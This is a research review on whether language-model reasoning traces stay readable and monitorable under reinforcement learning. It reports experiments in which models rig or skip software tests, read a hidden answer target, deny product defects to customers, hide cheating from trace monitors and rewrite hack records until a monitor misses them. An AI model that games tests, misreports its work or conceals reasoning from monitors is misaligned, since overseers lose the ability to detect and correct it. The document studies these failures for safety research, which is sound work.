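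Against this grader, the model wrote much the same nonsense for every problem. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a copy trained to answer without a reasoning trace, and far below that of a model using readable reasoning. After about 4,000 training steps and roughly a billion generated tokens, the model had produced no reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. The researcher didn't search thoroughly for the best training settings with the stronger grader, and one reader guessed that the model was 10 to 1,000 times too small to succeed.

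### Temperature, KL terms and length budgets

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026, tested pressures that might indirectly produce unreadable reasoning. The researchers trained two models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and a larger collection that also included olympiad problems. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

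The runs differed in three ways, including the sampling temperature T. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A token that is 1,000 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only 100 times as likely at 1.5. Some runs also had an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens.

The second was the KL term, whose sign they reversed in some runs so that it rewarded distance from the reference model. The third was a length budget, which lowered the reward for going over or under the target.

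| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 with an entropy bonus, school problems | Accuracy steady or rising in several runs, with more and more nonsense between readable steps |
| Temperature 1.3, or no entropy bonus, school problems | Little or no odd text |
| Temperature 1.5 without a bonus, about 64,000 problems from the larger collection | Correct answers with occasional nonsense, even when sampled at temperature 1 |
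| Reward for distance, ordinary or high temperature | Often correct, with a readable solution followed by long strings of junk |
| Reward for distance, temperature 0.3 | Correct and often fully readable |
| Mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens | Accuracy of 86.5% and 88.8%, but still about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems |
| Budget of 50 tokens | Traces of the right length with almost no useful calculation |
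| Budget that shrank during training | Generally readable traces of about 180 tokens, with accuracy down from a peak of 80% to 47% |

High temperature most reliably produced traces that combined strange tokens with correct answers. In one example, the model works out how many weeks of babysitting will pay for a phone. Foreign characters and fragments of code interrupt the trace, but the two necessary calculations, 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 ÷ 80 = 7, are intact and readable. The model seems to have learned to ignore the strange tokens. The researchers inferred this from reading the traces and did not test it by training a model on traces with those tokens removed.

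Rewarding distance from the reference model produced an even easier shortcut. The model solved the problem normally, then repeated a meaningless pair of symbols hundreds of times, which increased the distance without affecting the calculation. At a temperature of 0.3, the model rarely sampled this kind of repetition, so the reward had little of it to reinforce.

None of the length budgets produced compressed but working reasoning. One reader who trained Qwen3-4B to forecast events reported that longer length targets made its traces less readable. The task was too hard for the model to reason about productively, and its traces were getting shorter, so the reader began to penalise lengths far from a target. Targets around 600 tokens gave normal text, 1,000 gave strange text and about 1,600 gave complete gibberish. The reader had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests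 that pressure to write more can lead a model to produce gibberish, as pressure to write less can.

### New tasks and familiar ones

High temperatures and rewards for distance are unusual in practice. Sullivan and Koller looked for drift under more ordinary conditions. They trained three small models on school mathematics, five times each with outcome rewards and five times each on worked solutions. Three other small models then read longer and longer portions of each trace, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to.

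For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, the traces from outcome-based training were harder to follow than those from supervised training, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller think this is because the task was less new to Qwen. Before training, either Qwen's first or its last answer was right on about 61% of problems, although it often failed to stop after answering. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started below 10% on the same measure and had to learn more.

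The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the others in other ways too. The supervised models used for comparison also imitated worked solutions, which gives their traces an advantage in clarity. The drift was mild in any case. In one Llama trace, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backwards, but a reader can still tell what it means.

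### What holds a trace to ordinary language

Premise 4 is false as it stands, since several things hold traces to ordinary language. What matters is how strongly they do so.

The most general reason reasoning might stay readable is pretraining. A model starts out writing human language, so the traces available for training to reinforce are in human language. Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Even when traces change language, they often change to one the model knows better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes this shift back towards the model's dominant language as a known effect of training. Some readers may not understand the new language, but the change isn't a move towards a private code.

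Warm-up traces can strengthen these habits or pass on bad ones. Some participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* think a good set of starting traces is enough to keep later reasoning readable. The o3 researcher suggests instead that developers of readable models may have trained the traces directly. One of the participants objects that any readable model could be explained away by assuming undisclosed training, and adds that o3's traces became less readable when OpenAI trained on them.

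Developers can also keep training the model on supervised examples during reinforcement learning. In its final stage of training, *CWM* drew a third of its data from the supervised examples used earlier, at a tenth of the usual weight. This affects reasoning traces only if the examples contain them, and it pushes the model's traces towards the style of those in the examples.

A KL penalty directly discourages unusual words, but often weakly. Suppose the reference model gives "marinade" one chance in a million at some point, and the trained model writes it there almost every time. The divergence at that point is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With DeepSeek-AI's weight of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.014, which is small beside the credit a token gets in a correct answer. Each time DeepSeek-AI updated the reference model, the penalty stopped applying to habits the trained model had already learned.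 Other developers leave the penalty out, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also reports training without it.

If unreadable text has no accuracy advantage, the reward doesn't consistently favour it, so even a weak penalty that steers the model away from it may be enough to keep reasoning readable. The same penalty would probably be too weak if unreadable text did improve accuracy. The strength of premise 4 therefore depends on premise 2, for which there is little evidence.

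### Text left over from training

Jose considers three explanations for the unreadable text that has already appeared. It may be a meaningless artefact of unstable training, a vestige that training reinforced because it accompanied correct answers, or an efficient private code.

The idea of vestigial text comes from Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL*. Biddulph came to think that many useless tokens in a trace survive training because they appear alongside useful ones, having first expected training to remove them all. Suppose one of 16 samples is right and happens to contain a meaningless phrase. The phrase gets the same credit as the useful steps and becomes more likely along with them. Over many samples, these chance associations should cancel out. But once a phrase appears in nearly every sample, right or wrong, there are almost no samples without it for comparison, so the reward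 no longer removes it.

Biddulph's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for following a hidden rule, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned it, and wrote about other features of the application instead. Biddulph predicted that the trained model no longer needed this text, and Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, tested the prediction by making the model answer immediately.

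| Condition | Decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, with a prompt that asks only for a decision | 81.3% |
| Immediate answer, with the original prompt that asks for reasoning | 73.6% |

Biddulph concludes that the model could mostly apply the rule without its trace, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. Changing only the prompt's instructions recovered almost eight points, which supports that explanation. But the model was choosing between two options. If half the applications called for approval, guessing would score 50%, and even after that recovery the model would have kept only 63% of its advantage over guessing. Briefly training it to answer without a trace would show whether the remaining drop came from confusion about the format or from needing the trace.

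Another result from the same study fits the idea better. Some rules were sensible, such as approving applicants with a positive net income, and others were perverse, such as approving applicants with a negative net income. At the start of training, a model that mentioned income usually treated a high income as good, which led to correct answers under the sensible rule and wrong answers under the perverse one. Across the rules, training tended to increase mentions of a feature when mentioning it was initially associated with correct answers, and to reduce them when it was associated with wrong ones.

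Jose uses "vestigial" in a different sense. For Biddulph, vestigial tokens are useless to the trained model, and removing them hurts only because the model has adapted to their presence. Jose thinks the tokens may contain no reasoning but still trigger computation that the model uses. In that case they are load-bearing, even though a monitor can learn nothing from them.

The loan model's text was in ordinary English, so the example doesn't explain why vestigial text would become unreadable. Jose suggests that the few words that move a trace from one line of reasoning to the next contribute most to the final answer. If training concentrates on those words, the text around them may become less readable.

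### Telling the explanations apart

Biddulph proposes training the model on traces with the unreadable text removed, as did the reader who objected to Jose's truncation test. Biddulph also suggests a version that replaces the text with dots. The explanations predict different results from this training.

| Explanation | After deleting the text | After replacing it with dots | Unreadable attempts compared with readable ones |
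|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of unstable training | No loss | No loss | No better, possibly worse |
| Vestigial in Biddulph's sense | No loss | No loss | About the same |
| Vestigial in Jose's sense | Some loss | Little or no loss | About the same |
| Efficient private code | Loss | Loss | Better |

Deleting the unreadable text can't show whether it is an artefact or a vestige in Biddulph's sense, but the history of the training run might. An artefact should appear when training becomes unstable, whether or not it accompanies correct answers, while a vestige should spread from samples that earned a reward.

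The idea that unreadable reasoning is an efficient code has the least support. Jose found almost no relation between QwQ's legibility and its accuracy on repeated attempts at the same question, whereas a better language should have made the model more accurate when it used it. Jose also rejects the simplest version of the artefact explanation, but relies on the disputed truncation test to do so. The gibberish in the January experiments looks like an artefact or a vestige in Biddulph's sense, since the models apparently worked around it.

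o3's private vocabulary doesn't fit any of the three well. "Watchers" had a recognisable meaning that mattered to the reasoning, so it wasn't empty, but nothing suggests that it worked better than "graders". 1a3orn lists natural drift as a separate possibility and compares it to the language of people isolated on an island, which changes over the centuries without becoming better suited to the place. If that is right, keeping the original vocabulary should cost no accuracy.

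1a3orn also suggests that the causes can act in sequence. Strange tokens might begin as accidents, survive because filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought, and eventually take on a role in the reasoning. A commenter on the January experiments expects something similar, because once gibberish is in the trace, making some use of it brings at least as much reward as ignoring it. If so, experiments that looked at different stages could find the gibberish useless, replaceable or necessary without contradicting one another.

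### From small experiments to long training

The small experiments were short by industrial standards. A January run on school problems lasted 234 steps, or about 150,000 attempts. *CWM*'s first stage lasted 14,125 steps of up to 8.4 million tokens each, a maximum of about 119 billion tokens. A third of those came from supervised examples. At that maximum, the remaining two-thirds is nearly 80 times the number of tokens generated in the search that failed to find unreadable reasoning.

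Whether outcome reward reduces or increases gibberish may depend on how long training runs. A participant in the discussion of 1a3orn's typology quotes Meta's researchers as reporting that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but that "it can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in training on software engineering tasks. An experiment that stopped during the early decline would wrongly suggest that outcome-based training removes gibberish.

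Small models also face different problems from large ones. School mathematics takes only a few steps, and ordinary words and numbers express them well, so a new vocabulary would help little. A larger model working for hours on a software project might benefit more from its own shorthand and could use it more consistently. But it would also understand ordinary language better and might need to write less for each step. The failed search can't show which of these effects is stronger.

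The best large-scale evidence is still OpenAI's record of o3 before safety training, in which several words became more common and changed their meaning. Gradual drift is therefore a realistic outcome of long training on capabilities, but not an inevitable one, since other large models write much more ordinary traces.

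## What changes when the trace itself is rewarded or penalised

Under outcome-based training, a model is not penalised for writing "Let's hack" before it rigs a test. A developer who reads this may lower the reward for such traces, hoping that the model will stop cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by solving the problem honestly or by cheating without writing about it, and a monitor that reads only the trace gives both the same score.

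### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose a model has to make software tests pass. In 100 attempts, it rigs the tests and admits it in the trace 50 times, rigs them without admitting it 5 times, solves the problem honestly 10 times and fails 35 times. The reward is 1 for passing the tests, but a monitor cancels it whenever the trace admits cheating. Fifteen attempts then earn the reward, so the average is 0.15, and each honest solution and each silent cheat gets a credit of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The honest solutions get 8.5 in total and the silent cheats 4.25, so training reinforces honest solutions more overall, but only because the model found more of them.

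On a harder problem, the model might solve it honestly once and cheat silently five times. The totals are then 0.94 for the honest solution and 4.7 for the silent cheating, so training mostly teaches the model to leave its cheating out of the trace.

A monitor can shift the balance if it sometimes catches silent cheats as well. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests, c the chance that a rigged one does, and d the chance that the monitor flags a silent cheat. If the monitor never flags honest work, honesty earns more on average only when

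h > c · (1 − d)

With c = 0.95, the monitor has to catch just over 5% of silent cheats when h = 0.9 and more than 68% when h = 0.3. The penalty therefore works best on problems where the model has little to gain from cheating.

All this assumes that the model can cheat without a written plan, which is realistic when rigging a test takes only one edit.

### OpenAI's coding experiments

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the OpenAI experiments in which GPT-4o read a newer model's traces. Two hacks had spread to nearly all of that model's training environments. In one, the model used a bug to exit before all the tests had run, and in the other it raised an exception that made the testing framework skip the tests. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers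 could count how many instances each monitor had missed.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together | Alarms that the search confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and traces | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates both monitors' accuracy. They were meant to detect any kind of cheating, but alarms about other hacks count as false here. The monitor that read traces did detect other hacks, including cases where the model decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution.

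The researchers then tested a penalty on a less advanced model. It could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed all the tests but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's edits. This time the monitor read only the trace. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, but halfway through training the monitor was catching almost every case.

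A second copy of the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It wrote honest solutions more often than the first copy and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical trace, the model considered some reasonable fixes and named files it wanted to check, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

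Baker and colleagues compared this penalty with leaving the training reward alone and using the monitor to filter the finished model's solutions. The model made up to 32 attempts, and the first one the monitor accepted became its solution. Early in training, the penalised model solved more problems honestly than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised model's accepted solutions but stayed low among the unpenalised model's. The drawback of filtering was that, by the middle of training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

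A developer could keep the early gain by stopping training before the model learns to hide its cheating. But recognising that moment requires an independent measure of cheating. The researchers had one only because they built tasks with an easily detected cheat. A developer who had such a measure for every task would have much less need to read traces.

The cheat was easy to hide in this experiment because it took only one edit, though a monitor that also saw the model's actions might have noticed it. Baker and colleagues expect complex hacks to be harder to carry out without written reasoning, but more capable models may manage it. They also suggest that OpenAI's ordinary practice could create a much weaker pressure to hide hacks. When the monitor exposed a hack, the company repaired the training environment, which removes the hacks that models mention in their reasoning and leaves the others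 available. The researchers had found no evidence that these repairs were making hacks harder to detect.

Repeated feedback from a monitor can help a finished model evade it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes asking the model to rewrite records of cheating so that a monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one rewrite, the monitor still detected every tested hack often enough for it to be rated a severe issue. With up to 50 rewrites and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against that monitor.

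### How the trace reward relates to the task reward

Pressure on the trace can give a model an incentive to hide something, depending on how the trace reward relates to the task reward. The two agree if the trace reward raises the reward for the reasoning a model would naturally write to earn the highest task reward, conflict if it lowers the reward for that reasoning, and are unrelated if it makes no difference.

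OpenAI's penalty conflicted with the task reward. The easiest way to pass the tests was to rig them, and a model doing that would naturally write the plan in its trace. The penalty applied to the written plan, so the model could get the full reward for rigging a test only if its trace didn't reveal the plan.

A reward for writing the trace in one language is almost unrelated to the reward for correct answers. A model can multiply 12 by 4 in English or in Chinese, so it can satisfy the language reward and still write down the same calculation. But DeepSeek-AI saw a small loss in coding performance with such a reward, which suggests that the two rewards weren't completely unrelated.

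A reward for correct intermediate steps usually agrees with the task reward. In the egg problem, writing "12 × 4 = 48" earns credit for the step and also leads to the right answer. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewarding steps, known as process supervision, led models to correct conclusions for the right reasons. They note that their own penalty was also process supervision, so grading the steps doesn't ensure that the two rewards agree. They suggest grading only part of the trace and leaving the rest ungraded so that it can be used for monitoring.

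The same trace reward can be compatible with one task's reward and conflict with another's. If OpenAI had locked the test files, rigging them would have earned no reward, so a penalty for planning to rig them would have given the model no reason to hide such a plan. The penalty becomes harmful when the training environment rewards cheating, which is also when developers most want to know about the cheating.

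However, agreement doesn't prevent omissions. A length penalty can remove steps that a monitor would have used, without reducing accuracy or giving the model any reason to mislead.

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers can also train a model to disclose its cheating. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses followed a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first stage and 99% for a model first trained to resist the hints.

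The rate at which the model acknowledged the hints' influence rose from 8% to 42% after the first stage, then to 94% during reinforcement learning. The reward favoured following a hint and did not penalise admitting this, so admissions could increase along with the cheating, which the method made visible but did not prevent.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally put pressure on some of its models' traces. During parts of their reinforcement learning, the traces could be read by graders, which are language models that read a record of an attempt and help determine its reward. OpenAI discovered the problem by running a new automated system for detecting such exposure on past training runs.

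Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) assesses OpenAI's evidence about the effects of this accidental grading. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

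Seeing the trace did not measurably change the graders' scores. A grader that saw the trace agreed with one that did not about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.

Second, the models' scores on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

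OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, for example to make them sound more confident. It did not train enough to change the traits it studied, although all but one experiment applied pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the additional concern that the news would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. For example, a model might mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the traces that the grader reads. If the grader lowered the reward only for those traces, the model could learn to leave out such remarks while its monitorability score stayed the same.

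For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these traces would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which would be right if the model mentioned such a wish in 1% of the traces.) If the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, that share would still be about 150 million tokens, which the reviewer thinks could exceed the training in almost any published study of how quickly pressure damages traces.

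The grader comparison can't rule this out. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, which would hide an extra 1% of disagreement caused by reading the trace. OpenAI's deliberate experiments are more informative, but a model might learn to omit a rare remark much faster than it learns to sound confident.

The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying goals. Even then, the trace would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be evidence that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the 0.1% scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons, so the reassurance rests partly on trust in the company.

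Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidents of this kind. Warm-up training on older models' outputs may matter more, and the indirect effect of grading only outputs, which *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines, may too.

### Anthropic's repeated accidents

Anthropic's accident affected a larger share of training, about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In those episodes, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the traces. In some cases this code included preference models, which score outputs by what people are likely to prefer. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

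Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason invisibly or keep secrets. In one Anthropic test, paraphrasing the model's traces did not reduce its performance on mathematics problems, so the model wasn't relying on a code in the exact wording there. Another test gives the model a secret task alongside an ordinary one. In attempts with long traces, the model finished the secret task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

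Neither result isolates the effect of the accident, because Mythos Preview differs from earlier models in many ways and the same error had affected some of them. A reader of Redwood's post on the accident suggested a more useful comparison, between the model's control over its traces in the affected kinds of task and in software engineering. Other differences between the tasks could also explain any gap.

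Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) criticises Anthropic mainly for repeating the mistake of exposing reasoning traces to reward signals. An earlier, separate error had exposed traces in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the traces of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

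Redwood argues that checking the grader's exact input in 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected and the draws are independent, the chance that 100 samples include at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood therefore also proposes an automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

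In the post, Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case for these models doesn't rely heavily on readable traces, and that preserving them was not one of the company's top priorities. Redwood is more concerned that the same carelessness could undermine other measurements once models are more dangerous. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, but OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake shortly afterwards.

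Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of their training, but that the accidents are not the main cause. Greenblatt suspects models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the output, so training on one also changes the other. Redwood expects this kind of pressure to mainly affect what models tend to write when they don't need to, rather than make them much better at difficult reasoning without a trace.

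### Google's comparison of two training runs

OpenAI and Anthropic studied production models, where many things change at once. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Training put pressure on the traces during that run. Solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common over training, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common in the traces. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed access to the traces, the wording stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the best evidence that the pressure caused the change in wording, since ordinary training on the answers would have affected both runs.

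The percentages also suggest that the model may have begun to use milder language for the hacks it still mentioned, which a keyword search could miss. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, 1,000 hacks at the start would become 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from 112 to about 459, while hacks mentioned in the trace would fall from 888 to about 801. That drop of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking terms. This calculation is rough because the two percentages come from different measures.

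Google's run also did less damage than OpenAI's penalty, which left the monitor with almost nothing to detect. At the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible in the traces. But the proportion of hacks that didn't show in the traces more than tripled, even in this small run, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents can't be dismissed just because nobody intended to penalise the traces.

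### Rewarding a trace for information about the output

If pressure can make traces less informative, a different reward might make them more informative. One option is to reward the model whenever a monitor correctly predicts its behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found limited and inconsistent gains from this, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal gives little information about how the trace should change. This approach also requires developers to decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

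They instead reward mutual information between the trace and the output, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about what the model will do:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output, and H is the remaining uncertainty, averaged over the possible cases. Suppose a model rigs the tests in half of its attempts at a problem. Before anyone reads the trace, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will rig them. If the trace always reveals which it will do, the mutual information is 1 bit. If predictions based on the trace are correct 90% of the time, both when they predict rigging and when they predict an honest solution, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If traces before honest and rigged solutions look the same, the mutual information is zero.

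The training program already samples several attempts at each problem, so it can estimate the information in each trace by comparing it with the others. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the model's own probability, |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens, and the sum runs over the n traces sampled for the same prompt. Take four attempts and a one-token output. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero. A rigged test that follows an innocent-looking trace earns little if the model might just as well have rigged the test after any of the others.

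Two further rules shape the training. The program caps the rewards in each group at the level that separates the top quarter from the rest, so a model gains nothing extra by improving traces that are already informative. It also limits how far the model's output after a given trace can move from what the starting model would have written. The measure of this movement is the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ p(o)² / q(o) − 1

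where p is the new model's probability of an output after the trace, and q is the starting model's. Without such a limit, a model could adopt a private code, because the reward depends on how well the model predicts its own output and not on whether anyone else can. Suppose that after the trace "I'll fix the function", the starting model writes an honest fix 95% of the time and rigs a test 5% of the time. If training reversed those probabilities, the divergence would be about 17. The experiments allowed between 0.4 and 1.

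Yu and colleagues added their CIR or SR scores to a reward for correct answers. Anwar and colleagues use no task reward at this stage, which they treat as a separate round of training that can repair a model after something else has made its traces less informative.

### Three damaged models

The first damaged model was GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers had trained with a length penalty to write shorter traces. Another language model rated how completely and clearly each trace presented the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps with the length penalty, the average rating on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training reversed 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It reversed 42% of the drop on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 24% on the AIME mathematics contest.

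Anwar and colleagues say their three repairs recovered most or all of the lost monitorability, which overstates the results on those last two tests. The initial loss was also small on a four-point scale, and the score is another model's rating of the traces, which doesn't test whether a monitor can catch anything.

For the second, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. They used further tests, hidden from the model, to identify which of its passing solutions were hacks. The table shows the results before and after the repair, averaged over several runs.

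| Training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that solve the problem | Cheats the monitor catches | Other attempts it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the damaged model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The information reward alone made the remaining cheats easiest to catch, but it caused many false alarms, and more than two thirds of the attempts neither cheated nor solved the problem. Adding the χ² limit preserved much more of the model's programming ability but lowered its monitorability, as measured by OpenAI's g-mean², from about 0.44 to about 0.36. Undetected cheating still fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17% with the limit.

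Most of that improvement came from a change in behaviour. The researchers combined traces from one version of the model with code written by another, and found that the repaired model mainly wrote different traces, after which the damaged model would also have written correct code. They call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, in which the model behaves as before but starts to say what it is doing. The higher detection rate among the remaining cheats is consistent with some revelation too.

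The third damaged model, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that reads traces and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. Nothing had directly penalised the model's traces, but it had learned to be less open in them. Before the repair, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of scenarios that had one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, it denied the defect in 24.5% of them, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

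Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models they had not damaged. On three tests of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from part of a trace whether a 7-billion-parameter model would respond safely. The weaker of two monitors improved from 60.5% to 70.2% on one test, where guessing would score 50%, and by 3 to 5 points on the other two. There is weaker evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces. On a set of ethical judgements, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 15% to 18%. That increase is well within the margin of error, and the traces also nearly doubled in length.

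### Whether this escapes the objection

The information reward puts pressure on the trace, but there are good reasons to expect it to cause less obfuscation than OpenAI's penalty for admitting misconduct. OpenAI's penalised model gained by making a rigged solution look like an honest one, whereas under the information reward, traces that look the same before different outputs earn less. The training also uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn which signs a particular monitor looks for.

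However, the reward depends on whether the trace shows what the model will do, not why. A model that copies 43 from a leaked answer key can write "The answer is 43" in its trace without mentioning the key. This trace predicts the output perfectly and earns a high reward if the other attempts give different answers, but it doesn't make the copying any easier for a monitor to detect.

The guard against private codes has a similar gap, because it ties the meaning of each trace to the starting model. If that model already uses ordinary words in private senses, the guard makes those senses harder to change. If the starting model has learned to rig tests after innocent-looking traces, the guard also preserves some of that damage. The χ² limit discourages the repaired model from following such traces with honest code, so the model has to avoid them.

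Replacement can also remove evidence of a model's faults. In the customer-service experiment, the information reward without the χ² limit eliminated the false denials on the test scenarios. This was better for customers, but it left no denials for measuring the monitor's detection rate. A developer who used the method on a model with unknown faults could likewise lose evidence of them, which is close to Redwood's concern about OpenAI's accident.

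Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its trace. They checked for one sign of this, controllability, which is how often a model follows an instruction about the form or content of its own trace. On the science questions, they found no meaningful increase in it after accounting for trace length. They have not yet tested whether the gains persist through further training against a monitor, or whether the method works on failures that arise on their own in stronger models.

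## How grading only the output can still alter the trace

Even if a developer avoids accidents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and no grader ever reads a trace, training may still put pressure on the traces. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a penalty on the wording of answers can also change the wording of traces. A trace also influences the answer that follows it, so training can reinforce traces that lead to better-looking answers. And many training recipes include terms for stability or cost that apply to every token, including the trace's.

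### Penalties that spread from the answer

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, tested the first two effects on Qwen3-4B. The model earned a reward for solving a puzzle and lost some of it for saying something unwanted in its output. Nothing graded the trace.

In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether another object would. It gave an answer with a short explanation, and the penalty applied if the explanation contained the word "detector". In some runs, the word also disappeared from the traces, although it is the obvious word for reasoning about the puzzle.

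In another task, the model had to find the size of the largest island on a grid and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had shifted the program's target by a random amount, so the correct answer always failed. The model could pass only by editing the program or by reading the target, which was in a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the traces, but the model passed as often as before.

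In its traces, the model typically called the target the "answer" instead. In one trace, it wrote that the program is expecting the answer 22. A reader could still tell that the model had looked the number up, so this penalty changed a word but did not hide the cheating.

A third penalty did more damage. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model's explanations of its commands mentioned reading the checking program, without seeing the commands or the trace. Over training, both the explanations and the traces mentioned this less. In most attempts, the model read the program and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. It didn't do this in the runs without a penalty.

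The runs with this penalty passed 82.6% of the time on average, 11 percentage points less than those without it. The gap could mean that hiding the cheat makes the task harder, but these runs lasted only 10,000 attempts. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in a single run of 40,000 attempts, the pass rate reached 87%, and the penalty the traces would have received if the judge had graded them fell to 0.05.

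### Two causes and two remedies

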